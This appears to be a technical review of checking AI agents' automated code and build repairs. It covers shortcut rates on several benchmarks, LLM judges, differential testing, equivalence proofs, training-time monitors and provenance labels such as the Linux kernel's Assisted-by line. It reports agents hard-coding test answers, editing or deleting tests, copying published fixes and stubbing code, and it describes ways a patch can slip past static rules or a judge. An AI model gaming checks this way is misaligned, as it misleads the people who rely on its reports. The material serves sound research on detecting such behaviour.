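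### Hidden tests, judges and watched files

When an honest solution can also pass, researchers need a way to identify shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods on 154 hard algorithmic problems: holding back some of the tests, asking LLM judges to read the final code, and checking whether the agent had changed the test files.

On the 145 clearly stated problems, blatant shortcuts were rare. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers once, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so three times, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro altered the tests once. On the nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the text, the three agents hard-coded answers four, three and two times, respectively. The numbers are small, but agents seem to hard-code answers mainly when an honest solution is unlikely to pass.

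Claude Code also wrote 30 partial solutions to the clear problems, such as a program that solved small cases correctly and printed 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues consider these undesirable but do not count them as reward hacking.

Hidden tests were a poor way to separate honest attempts, partial solutions and hard-coded solutions. On six clear problems, Claude Code passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Two of those solutions were honest attempts, three were partial and one was hard-coded. Another three partial solutions also passed the hidden tests. Checking for changed test files exposed the one real case from Gemini CLI, but it also flagged five cases where the agent had deleted the files after passing, probably to tidy up.

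Gabor and colleagues found LLM judges highly effective on the clear problems. But human reviewers mainly checked solutions that one of the three methods had flagged, so the trial could easily have missed shortcuts that escaped all three. *ImpossibleBench* is a better test of what judges miss, because every attempt that passes its tests breaks the specification. Its LLM monitors caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

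Hidden tests are more informative when agents write large programs. In Zhao and colleagues' 30 tasks, the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Adding visible tests did not reliably narrow it. Tests that combined features cut the gap for a database from 35 points to 9 but widened it for a C compiler by 25 points.

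The "compiler" that looked up stored answers also shows how a shortcut can be selected without any training. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the candidate with the best visible score, which was the lookup table. A repair system makes much the same kind of selection when it generates several patches and keeps one that builds, even if its model was never trained on build results.

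### Copying a fix that already exists

A shortcut can also produce a correct patch, as when agents in *MiMo-V2.6* worked from a project's published fix. SWE-bench Pro uses bugs that developers have already fixed, so an agent may find the fix instead of working it out. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the existing fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's history.

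When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

The 63% is therefore not a rate of bad repairs. A copied fix normally behaves as the developers wanted, and a team with a broken build might be glad the agent found it. Jain accepts that searching the surrounding code and the web is part of the task for some evaluations.

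In Cursor's tests, access to existing fixes affected newer models' scores more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the restrictions, while Cursor's Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that violations also rose across model generations, but then fell steeply. It counted a violation only if the record showed that an agent had knowingly used an improper method that affected, or was meant to affect, its score. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks it compared, violations rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, they rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

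The newest models may have stopped looking for the answers, or they may have had less opportunity to find them. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to project history and the internet, and they decline to attribute the newest models' behaviour to better alignment. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly all of them still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments that leak answers, but testing models after training cannot establish where the habit came from.

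All these rates depend on the judges. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents with internet access rebuilt whole programs and were told not to cheat. Nine LLM judges voted on each attempt and flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up source code. For the same models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

### Which shortcuts would help with a broken build

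Most of these trials use tests as the check, and many of the shortcuts would be pointless if the build only compiled the code.

| Shortcut | Effect on the program | Helps if the build runs no tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling or editing a test | None directly, but any fault it exposed remains | Only if the test itself does not compile |
| Changing correct code to satisfy a wrong test | Wrong behaviour | No |
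| Storing the answers to known tests | Right only for those inputs | No |
| Retrieving the existing fix | Usually none beyond the fix | Yes |
| Deleting or stubbing the failing code | Missing behaviour | Yes |

The trials provide little evidence on deletion and stubbing, the shortcuts that matter most for a build-only check. The Java upgrades provide the most, but May and colleagues do not report how many of the coverage failures came from deleted code and how many from disabled tests. Stubbing can also leave coverage almost unchanged, because it reduces both the total number of lines and the number that the tests run.

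The rates from contradictory tests probably overstate how often agents take shortcuts on ordinary build failures, because an agent in those trials cannot pass honestly, while a broken build normally has a genuine fix. But if the fix is beyond the agent's ability, deletion may be the only way it can make the build pass. Results from Gui and from Gabor and colleagues both suggest that shortcuts would then become more common.

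Results from trials with planted shortcuts may not carry over to real work, where agents may seldom meet such opportunities. In *CheatBench* (2026), newer agents found more of the planted clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and acted on more of those they found, but the tasks in that comparison did not include software engineering. When an agent repairs a broken build, the shortcut doesn't have to be planted, because the agent can already delete the failing code.

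## Semantic validation: checking whether a repair preserves behaviour

A repair that deletes the failing code can pass any check that only compiles the program. Semantic validation compares the repaired program with a record of how it should behave, such as the developer's fix, the expected results in a test or the last version that built. This comparison can remove many bad patches. In a trial by Meta (2025), language models wrote a patch that built and stopped the crash for about 60% of the security faults they were given. Only 5% to 11% of the faults had a patch that also passed two further checks. Experts rejected more than half of the passing patches they examined from one model.

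### An LLM judge that sees the developer's fix

Li and colleagues used a language model, Kimi-K2.5, as the judge in training. It reads the compilation error, the agent's patch and a trimmed version of the developer's fix. It runs neither version of the program, so it may miss a consequence in a part of the repository that neither patch shows.

Li and colleagues audited the judge on 400 patches that compiled, 100 from each of four differently trained agents. Each set of 100 contained 50 patches the judge had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Two people who knew the build system labelled every patch without knowing the judge's verdict or which agent had written it, and a third person settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 93.0% of the patches. The judge's verdict matched the final human label on 90.0%.

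| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 176 | 24 |
| Judge rejected | 16 | 184 |

Of the 24 patches the judge wrongly accepted, 11 suppressed the compiler's message without repairing the cause. Seven changed unrelated behaviour, and six were workarounds such as disabling a warning. In the tax example, a patch might suppress the message by adding a one-argument version of `tax_rate` that always uses the current year. The code would build and most totals would be right, but an invoice from 2019 would get the wrong rate.

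The 16 wrongly rejected patches were acceptable repairs that did not resemble the developer's. Ten had the same effect as the developer's patch but made the change in a different place or form, and six used a different correct approach.

The judge's error rates for each verdict are more useful than the overall 90%. About 12% of the patches it accepted were wrong, and 8% of those it rejected were acceptable. If these rates hold for the agent trained with step scores, about 25 of its 212 accepted repairs would be wrong and about 12 of its 147 rejected ones would be acceptable, which would lower its rate of correct repairs from the reported 53% to about 50%. Li and colleagues use a different correction and get 51.7%. By either estimate, the judge's errors are too small to explain most of the improvement from training.

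The audit also tested whether the agents had learned to exploit the judge. Three of the four agents had trained on the judge's verdict, and the fourth had trained on build results alone. If the first three had learned to fool the judge, agreement between the judge and the human reviewers should have been lower for their patches than for the fourth agent's. It was 90% or 91% for the three agents and 89% for the fourth.

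However, the audit could have missed a modest amount of exploitation. Human reviewers rejected 5 of the 50 accepted patches from the fully trained agent, which is consistent with a true rejection rate of about 4% to 21%. They compared each patch with the same trimmed fix that the judge saw, so an error in the trimming could have misled them too.

### A judge that matches experts who disagree

The judge in the study by Sun and colleagues assigns each repair to one of four classes using only the broken code, the compiler error and the proposed repair, with no developer's fix for comparison. Sun and colleagues asked five experts to classify 100 repairs in the same way. The judge's agreement with the experts' most common answer was 0.602, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.592. They conclude that the judge is reliable.

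The scores are macro F1 scores. For a single class, F1 combines precision (how often the judge is right when it assigns that class) with recall (how many of the true members it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In Li and colleagues' audit, precision for the accepted patches was 0.88 and recall was 0.917, giving an F1 of 0.898. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, weighting each class equally however rare it is.

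The experts' low agreement score of 0.592 suggests that the classes are hard to tell apart or that the experts understood them differently. A judge that agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with each other may therefore still be wrong in a large share of cases.

The comparison also favours the judge. Sun and colleagues scored the judge against the experts' collective answer but scored each expert against other individual experts, and a collective answer is usually more accurate than one person's. Suppose five experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time and make mistakes independently. Their majority answer is then right about 90% of the time. A judge with the same skill would agree with a single expert 62.5% of the time, but with the majority about 70% of the time. A judge as good as the experts should therefore have clearly beaten their score, but this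 one beat it by 0.01, a gap that could come from one or two answers on 100 repairs.

However, the macro F1 may understate how well the judge performs in training. The reward depends only on whether the judge classes a repair as a genuine fix, so confusing an excessive modification with an invalid fix doesn't change it. The judge also accepted only 0.9% of the answers from the model that had learned to delete code, so it evidently detected wholesale deletion. There is no reported figure for how many of the repairs it called genuine were wrong according to the experts.

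A judge that is as accurate on average as a human reviewer could still be a worse training signal. If the judge always accepts one kind of bad patch, the agent can learn to earn reward by producing that kind, whereas it would learn little from a human reviewer's mistakes if they were scattered. Sun and colleagues suggest combining several judges or adding static analysis tools, which would help most if the added checks made different mistakes from the original judge.

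### Running the repaired program

The simplest way to check the behaviour of a repair that builds is to run tests that the agent could not see while it worked. In the tax example, a test could create a current invoice for 100 in a region with a 10% rate and expect a total of 110. The commented-out call (120), the stub (0) and the early return (100) all fail this test. The patch that calls `tax_rate` correctly but lowers the fallback rate to zero passes it, and catching that patch requires another test, with an invoice that has no region.

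A tool can generate thousands of such invoices, but each test also needs an expected result. If the result comes from the developer's fix, the test can reveal any difference between the repair and that fix that its input triggers. If a language model works out the result from a written description, any misunderstanding of the description can make the expected result wrong.

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports any difference in their outputs, so nobody has to write down the expected results. After a broken build, it is natural to compare the repaired code with the last version that built. But the upstream change may require different output, as it does for the 2019 invoice, and the test then reports the genuine fix as a change in behaviour.

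A tester can separate the invoicing code from the upstream change by replacing `tax_rate` in both versions with a stand-in that returns a fixed rate for each region, regardless of year. The old code and the genuine fix then give the same totals for every invoice, while all three shortcuts and the lowered fallback rate differ from the old code. However, this test can no longer detect a repair that takes the year from the wrong date. To detect that, the tester would also have to record which year each version passes to the function and know which year is right.

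Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, usually to find crashes and memory errors. It needs no expected output and can reach cases nobody would think to test. It would miss the shortcuts in the tax example because none of them makes the program crash. A stub that returns zero is less likely to crash than the code it replaced. Fuzzing is much more useful when it supplies the inputs for a differential test.

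Researchers who study security repairs often combine these methods. *PatchEval* (2025), a benchmark of vulnerability repair, compares patches with the developers' own and runs security and functionality tests in a sandbox. The functionality tests matter because an agent can often block an attack by disabling the feature that the attacker used.

### Security patches that stopped the crash

Meta's AutoPatchBench, published in April 2025, shows how much these further checks can change a result. It contains 136 faults that fuzzers found by crashing C and C++ programs, each with a developer's verified fix. Meta tested several language models on the 113 simpler faults, whose cause lies in a single function.

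Meta's patch generator gives the model the crash report and the source code of the functions listed in it. The model rewrites one function. The generator then builds the program and runs the input that caused the crash. If the build fails or the program still crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to a limited number of attempts.

The fuzzing and differential tests run after this process finishes. The original fuzzer runs on the patched program for ten minutes. A debugger then compares the patched program with the developer's fixed version as both process inputs collected from fuzzing. Because the model and the developer may have changed different functions, the tool finds the point where the chains of function calls leading to the two changes meet. Just above that point, it compares arguments, return values and local variables. This can reveal differences in the program's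 internal state that a comparison of final outputs could miss.

Each model produced a patch that built and stopped the crash for about 60% of the faults. After fuzzing and differential testing, that figure fell to between 5% and 11%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro it fell from 61.1% to 5.3%, so roughly one in eleven of its patches passed these tests. Meta does not claim that the trial can rank the models. The models are now old and the patch generator was deliberately basic, so current agents may do much better.

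Security experts then checked 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the ten minutes of fuzzing.

| | Experts accepted | Experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the differential test | 5 | 7 |
| Failed the differential test | 0 | 32 |

Of the 44 patches that passed fuzzing alone, 39 were wrong. The differential test removed 32 of these and no correct ones, but 7 of the 12 patches that passed it were still wrong, so passing was not enough to accept a patch. The experts found only five correct patches in the sample, too few to establish that the test rarely rejects good ones.

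Some of the errors may come from compromises in the test. If both versions time out, the test counts their behaviour as the same. It also ignores values that vary between repeated runs and any variable whose name contains "build" or "time", because these had caused false alarms. For some faults, the crashing input never reached the debugger's breakpoint in the developer's version, so there was nothing to compare.

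In Meta's own example, a harder case, a function copies text into a space that holds eight characters, and longer text overflows it. The suggested patch copies only the first seven characters and adds the end marker, so the program no longer crashes but silently cuts off the rest. That may be right for a display label and wrong for a customer's name. A test that runs only the crashing input would accept the patch in both cases.

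These programs already compiled before the repair, so the 60% doesn't measure how often patches fixed a build. Each patch also had to stop a known crash, which is a stricter requirement than building. A build-only check could let through an even larger share of wrong patches, although a missing argument is often easier to repair than a memory error.

### Static rules and equivalence proofs

Static rules for shortcuts compare the structure of the code before and after the repair, without running it. They can flag a patch that removes a function call, reduces a function's body to a constant return value, or switches off a compiler warning. In the tax example, these rules flag the commented-out call, the stub and the early return within seconds.

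The rules do not flag the lowered fallback rate, since the patch removes nothing. An agent could also get past them by keeping the call but discarding its result, with `tax_rate(inv.region, inv.year);` on a line of its own. The code still builds, but the rate stays at 20%. The rules also flag deletions that the developers would want, so it is safer to inspect a flagged patch more closely than to reject it automatically.

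A classifier can learn less obvious signs of a wrong patch. In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model to recognise code that looks different but means the same, such as a loop written in two ways, and then trained it on labelled patches for Java bugs. The model classified 88.35% of 2,274 patches correctly. These patches came from repair tools that had to pass tests, so its accuracy on patches that only had to build could be quite different. Zhang and colleagues propose using it to filter patches before slower checks or manual inspection.

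Proving equivalence is the most demanding check, and it is practical only for restricted code such as short functions. A tool translates two versions of a function into logical formulas, and a program called an SMT solver checks whether any input makes their results differ. Such an input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent under the assumptions in the formulas.

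For the tax example, the formulas could treat `tax_rate` as an unknown function that always returns the same number for the same region and year. The solver would quickly find that commenting out the call gives a different total from the developer's fix whenever a region's rate is not 20%. It could also prove that storing the year in a variable first changes nothing. A repair that takes the year from the payment date would fail once the solver tried an invoice whose two dates fall in different years.

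The proof covers only what the formulas include. If they leave out log messages, a repair that writes customers' details to a log can still count as equivalent. Proofs can also be too strict. In ordinary arithmetic, `net * (1 + rate)` equals `net + net * rate`, but a computer may round the two differently in the last digit, so the solver would report a counterexample that most developers would not care about.

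The table applies these checks to four faulty repairs. It assumes that the tests use current invoices with both dates in the same year, and that the differential test uses the stand-in for `tax_rate`.

| Check | Call commented out | Early return | Correct call, fallback lowered to 0 | Year taken from payment date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, with a region | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
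| Two tests, with and without a region | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Differential test against the old code | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Fuzzing for crashes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Static rule against lost calls | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Equivalence proof against the developer's fix | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

An LLM judge given the developer's fix could catch all four, but its verdict can't be predicted in the same way. Li and colleagues' judge sometimes accepted changes like the lowered fallback rate.

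### When an agent trains against the check

Using a check as a training reward can make it less effective, even if the check stays the same. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 90% of patches that add a one-argument `tax_rate`, but only 2% of other wrong patches. At first, 5 of every 100 wrong patches use the one-argument trick, and the judge accepts about 6 of the 100. Training makes the trick more common because it earns a reward far more often than other shortcuts. Once 60 of every 100 wrong patches use it, the judge accepts about 55 of the 100. An audit before training would have measured an error rate of about 6%, with no sign that it would rise.

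In one experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained models to write web pages and scored the pages with judges that looked at screenshots, in some cases together with the source code. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then used a judge that planned a series of clicks and keystrokes, ran them in a real browser and assessed the results. With this judge, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable, probably because extra code did not raise the score unless it made the page work better.

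In another experiment, the team trained a model to repair bugs by rewarding it for passing tests. Without further controls, the model passed the tests more and more often, but a growing share of its successes involved shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. The team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, and penalises suspicious behaviour. The table averages the results over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two.

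| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A team that tracked only the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. But the 0.56% comes from the same monitor that penalised the model during training, so it excludes shortcuts the monitor does not recognise. A looked-up fix may also behave correctly, so the table measures how the model passed the tests, not how many of its patches were wrong.

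The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, and proposes to keep changing the checks. For example, after each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads recent attempts, mainly those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any new kind of shortcut to the monitor's list. The team also uses a judge to remove training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that do not match them. For larger programs, it recommends updating the evaluator together with the model it evaluates, but it leaves this to future work and did not test it in a continuing loop.

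The general claim is broader than the experiments support. Li and colleagues found no sign of exploitation when they audited a training run of several hundred steps. Their judge compared each patch with a known fix, so it may have made fewer systematic errors that an agent could exploit than a judge of web design would. An agent that is more capable or trained for longer might still find some.

One precaution is to keep a check out of training and use it only to decide whether to accept a finished patch. For example, a team could reward its agent with an LLM judge and keep a set of differential tests for acceptance. The agent would then have no direct way to learn which patches those tests wrongly accept. The held-back check helps most if it works differently from the reward, because a second language model reading the same two patches may well make the same mistakes as the first.

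Repeated submissions can weaken a held-back check even without training. If a check wrongly accepts 10% of bad patches and an agent may submit ten bad patches until one passes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%, assuming the outcomes are independent. Choosing between trained models by their results on the check has a similar, though weaker, effect. Meta's patch generator used only the build and the crash to decide whether to try again, which kept the held-back checks separate from the retries. Meta also suggests using the patch generator's tooling as a training reward. If developers included the fuzzing and differential tests in that reward, they would need another check for acceptance.

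### Checking a new repair without a reference

Li and colleagues' judge, in its present form, and Meta's differential test both need a developer's fix, which a new build failure doesn't have. The remaining checks have to use the broken code, the last version that built or any tests the project already has.

CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind (2025), repairs security vulnerabilities in real projects. Its tools include static analysis, dynamic analysis (observing the program as it runs), differential testing, fuzzing and SMT solvers. A language model also compares the original and modified code to look for unintended changes. According to SecurityBrief, a patch goes to human reviewers only after checks indicate that it addresses the underlying problem, works as intended and follows the project's style. SecurityWeek reports that CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source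 projects in six months, but this figure does not measure how many wrong patches passed the automatic checks.

When the language model finds a problem, CodeMender can correct its patch and try again. This should improve many patches, but the agent is then also working to satisfy the model that reviews them. The final decision on a patch therefore needs to rest partly on evidence the agent did not receive as feedback.

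For a broken build, the options without a reference repair are as follows.

| Check | What it compares the repair with | Main cost | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Results that developers expected | Running and maintaining the tests | Anything the tests do not cover |
| Differential testing | Last version that built | Building both versions and explaining the differences | Old behaviour that should have changed |
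| Fuzzing | Only the absence of crashes | Computing time and a program to feed in the inputs | Wrong but orderly output |
| Static rules | The broken code | False alarms on proper deletions | Changed values |
| Equivalence proof | Last version that built | Specialist work, and only for small pieces of code | Whatever the formulas leave out |
| LLM judge | The broken code and the error message | Model calls and regular human audits | Plausible patches with the wrong meaning |

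Existing tests are the obvious place to start, because they can be used again as soon as the code builds. In some projects, the upstream change also breaks the tests, and the agent has to edit them. Reviewers then need to check that the agent has not disabled any tests. The coverage limit used in the Java upgrade trial can help with this check. Other projects have no usable tests.

Static rules take almost no effort and can run on every patch. Differential testing takes more preparation because the last working version needs its old dependencies to build. This is usually manageable for a failure from the same morning but gets harder with age, as the LinkedIn team found when it tried to rebuild past fixes. Reviewing the results takes even more effort, because a person has to decide which differences the upstream change required.

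Automatic checks can reduce that work. In Meta's expert review, the differential test would have cut the number of patches to read from 44 to 12 without discarding a correct one. But that test compared patches with the developer's fix. Comparing them with the last version that built would flag some correct repairs too, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

An LLM judge can work without a reference, as Sun and colleagues' does, but it then has to infer what the code is meant to do. The Qwen Team studied a related task, in which an evaluating agent had only a written specification and a finished program. Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program before grading it, which hid the faults, and some made excuses for failed tests. Better instructions raised the rate at which the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9%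 to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%. In a separate comparison, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 70.4%. Judging a three-line repair should be easier than judging a whole program, but a judge given only a compiler error has no description of what the program should do.

The upstream change can supply some of the missing information. Differential testing against the last successful build accepts the repair that always passes the current year to `tax_rate`, but a judge given the tax team's change would be more likely to detect that older invoices now need a different rate. Li and colleagues gave their agent a record of recent changes, which is also available for a new failure, but they did not give it to their judge. The judge's 90% agreement is therefore not evidence of how well a judge would do with the upstream change instead of the developer's fix.

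## Provenance tracking: recording where a repair came from

Every practical check on a repair misses some faults, so a team that accepts automated repairs will eventually find a wrong one in its code. The team then needs to know which agent wrote the repair, what information the agent had, which checks ran, and whether the same agent made the same mistake elsewhere. The code rarely shows this. For example, a commented-out call looks the same whether a language model or a programmer wrote it. A provenance record preserves this information from the time of the repair.

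### A record for the tax repair

Li and colleagues started from data that already contained part of a provenance record. For each failed build, they had a snapshot of the repository, the build configuration, the compiler's error log and the developer's repair, which is enough to reproduce the failure and see how a person fixed it. A record of an automated repair also has to include the agent's model, instructions and tools, because its behaviour depends on them.

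The invented record below is for the version of the tax example where the agent takes the year from the payment due date. Long items such as the error log are stored separately, and the record holds a digest of each one. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

```yaml
failing_build:
  start_commit: 7c1e09a
  upstream_change: e40b7d2         # tax team adds the year
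  configuration: sha256:91d0...
  error_log: sha256:5be2...        # "too few arguments"
agent:
  version: build-repair 2.3
  model: example-model-2026-09-14
  instructions: sha256:c07a...
tool_calls:
  - view invoice.cpp
  - view tax.h
  - search "year" in invoice.h
  - edit invoice.cpp               # passes inv.due_year
  - build                          # succeeds
checks:
  build: passed, 1 run
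  tests: 2 of 2 passed
  lost_call_rule: passed
  differential_test: not run
result:
  patch: sha256:2f6b...
  commit: b93f510
approved_by: M. Okafor, 2026-10-02
```

Every entry in this record is true, but the repair is wrong. The two tests used invoices whose dates fall in the same year, so they could not expose the mistake. Provenance shows how much evidence there was for accepting a repair, but it can't establish that the repair is correct. Here, nobody ran a differential test, and the agent never opened the tax team's change, which might have explained which date the new parameter refers to.

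An entry for a check that did not run is as useful as the other entries. The Linux kernel documentation's guidance on *AI Coding Assistants* requires an AI tool to state explicitly if it could not build or test a fix, because maintainers waste time on unverified reports and untested fixes. The number of runs also matters, because an agent that rebuilt five times until an unstable build passed has weaker evidence than one whose build passed the first time. A record containing only "passed" would hide this difference.

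A provenance record needs separate entries for the agent and the model. In a July 2026 kernel mailing-list discussion, Theodore Ts'o pointed out that the same model can run inside different coding tools, and that the choice of tool has started to matter. New instructions can also change an agent's behaviour while its model stays the same.

### Labels in the commit message

The simplest form of provenance is a line in the commit message, the note that accompanies each change in a project's history. The Linux kernel tried this on a large scale in 2026. Its documentation asked contributors who had used AI tools to add a line in this format:

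`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

The optional tools are programs that analyse code. A separate line, `Signed-off-by`, certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. AI agents may not add this line. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The sign-off identifies who is responsible for the change, but it cannot prove that they read it.

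An `Assisted-by` line proves even less, because contributors type it themselves. A proposed automatic check, *[PATCH v2] scripts/checkpatch*, examines only the line's format. It accepts `FOO:BAR.baz` but warns about `JustAName`.

Most contributors who used AI probably left the label out. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the kernel news site LWN, which found the label on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the cycle for version 7.3. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. The two figures do not give a compliance rate, because one counts changes and the other counts people. But even if only half of the changes had involved AI, only about a fifth of those would have been labelled.

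Some contributors had not read the rule, and others feared a backlash. In January, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, had already objected that people who send poor AI-generated patches do not label them. If he is right, the labels are missing from the patches where reviewers would most want them.

In July, the kernel developer Jeff Layton (2026) proposed a patch to drop the requirement. He argued that the data were flawed and that nobody had explained why the project collected them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, replied in the discussion that he wanted to know when contributors had used a language model so that he could review their patches accordingly. He added that contributors who lied about it would be responsible for the lie.

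Others disagreed about whether an unenforceable rule does any good. In a related kernel discussion, one developer objected that a maintainer can never prove that an unlabelled patch came from a model, so the rule penalises honest contributors. Another answered that concealment is also risky, because maintainers who discover it will trust that contributor less. Both effects could be real, and which is larger depends on how often maintainers find out.

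Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a smaller change that would have removed the model's name and shortened the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that product names gave software companies free advertising and added little information. One maintainer was already stripping the labels from patches before applying them. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording how the contributor had used the model instead, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. This would partly answer a question raised in the discussion of Layton's patch about how much help requires a label, since a model that writes a whole patch creates different risks from one that only helps to reproduce a bug.

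Linux Stans reports that the kernel's maintainers agreed in October to drop the label. They still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but suggested putting that information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches and normally stays out of the permanent history. A later version of the guidance has no section on attribution but keeps the human submitter's duties.

A cover letter is enough if the information matters only during review, as one opponent of the labels argued, but it is much less useful afterwards. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when someone later finds a serious defect, it will be hard to tell whether a language model introduced it. Kubernetes, another large open-source project, also keeps the disclosure out of the commit message. According to a post in the Fedora forum thread *Bad example?*, the project wants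 it in the description of the pull request, the web page where reviewers discuss a change.

A company that runs its own repair agent can avoid much of this trouble because the system can label each patch automatically when it commits it, whereas the kernel relied on thousands of people to report their own habits. The label will still be missing when a developer copies the agent's patch and commits it under their own name.

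### Do labels change how people review?

Anecdotal evidence from the Linux kernel suggests that provenance labels can affect how well a patch is reviewed. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, version 6.15 included a patch that was written entirely by a language model but not labelled as such. The patch had been reviewed and tested, and it worked, but it made the kernel slower. Torvalds accepted that it had not been properly reviewed, partly because the label was missing.

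Labels can also make reviewers less willing to help. One kernel reviewer wrote that he tries to help first-time contributors with small clean-up patches, but not if a patch seems to come from AI, because the purpose of reviewing such patches is to encourage new people. A similar reaction to an automated build repair could delay a good patch or lead contributors to hide where their patches came from.

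None of these accounts concerns an automated repair agent or compares the defect rates of labelled and unlabelled patches. Even a direct comparison could mislead, because people who disclose their use of AI may also be more careful in other ways. Labelled patches could then have fewer defects even if the label prevented none. A fairer test would give the same patches to two groups of reviewers and show the label to only one group.

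### Signed records

Anyone who can edit a commit message can forge a label, but a digital signature is much harder to forge. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed text has not changed.

The open-source framework in-toto applies signatures to the steps of making software. A project's owner lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its input and output files. A verifier can then check that the right people performed the steps and that the files from one step match those used in the next. The framework also defines a general format for signed claims, which it calls attestations. Each contains the digest of the item it describes, the type of claim and the details, so a team could sign the whole tax record as a custom type.

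SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security requirements that includes a standard attestation for builds. The attestation records the finished program's digest, the service that ran the build, and the build's inputs, including the source commit. The first build level only requires a project to provide this information. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the commands a build runs.

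The third level's rule about keys matters especially for repair agents because they can usually run shell commands. If an agent can reach the signing key, it can sign a record of tests that never ran. A separate service therefore has to run the final checks, record the results and sign them. The signature proves that this service issued the record, but readers still have to trust that the service works properly.

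Signatures can also fail when someone applies a patch to a different version of the code. Morrison (2026), in *[PATCH] Documentation*, proposed an optional signed label for kernel commits that covered a digest of the complete source tree. Kernel developers send patches by email, and maintainers often apply them to a newer tree, which no longer matches the signed digest even though nobody tampered with the patch. Morrison withdrew the proposal after another developer pointed this out. The tax record avoids part of the problem by storing a digest of the patch and a separate identifier for the final commit, which the merging service can add.

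### Traces of what the agent did

A trace is the step-by-step part of a record. The automated kernel-testing service syzbot publishes some of its agents' traces. One entry in syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026) gives the time and the agent's name (patch-evaluator), model (gemini-3.1-pro-preview), instructions and result. The agent had to decide whether a patch proposing to shorten the kernel's AI label was worth testing with random inputs. It decided against testing because the patch changed only documentation. Anyone can compare that explanation with the patch.

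This layout is specific to syzbot. Agent Trace, a draft format that the coding-tool company Cursor published in early 2026, is meant to work across tools. It links ranges of lines in a file to the model and conversation that produced them. That suits newly written code, but a deletion leaves no lines to link to. A record of build repairs therefore has to attach to the whole change, or it could miss deletions, the most common shortcut.

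Full traces take more space than an agent's closing summary, but they contain more of what a reviewer needs. In Ozer and Nti's trial, agents that took shortcuts were far more likely to mention the faulty test in their recorded reasoning than to explain it clearly in their final reports. But recorded reasoning is still text that the model wrote, and it may leave out what determined an edit. The commands and file changes are firmer evidence if the system around the agent logged them.

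| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI label in a commit | Somebody declared the use of AI | Whether the label is accurate, and whether unlabelled changes used AI |
| Human sign-off | A named person accepted responsibility | Whether that person understood the change |
| SLSA build attestation | A particular service reported building this program from this commit | The build service, and everything about how the source came to be written |
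| in-toto records for each step | Holders of approved keys signed matching steps | The key holders, and the quality of each step |
| Agent trace | The logged commands, edits and results | The logging system, and the model's account of its reasons |

### Finding and undoing bad repairs

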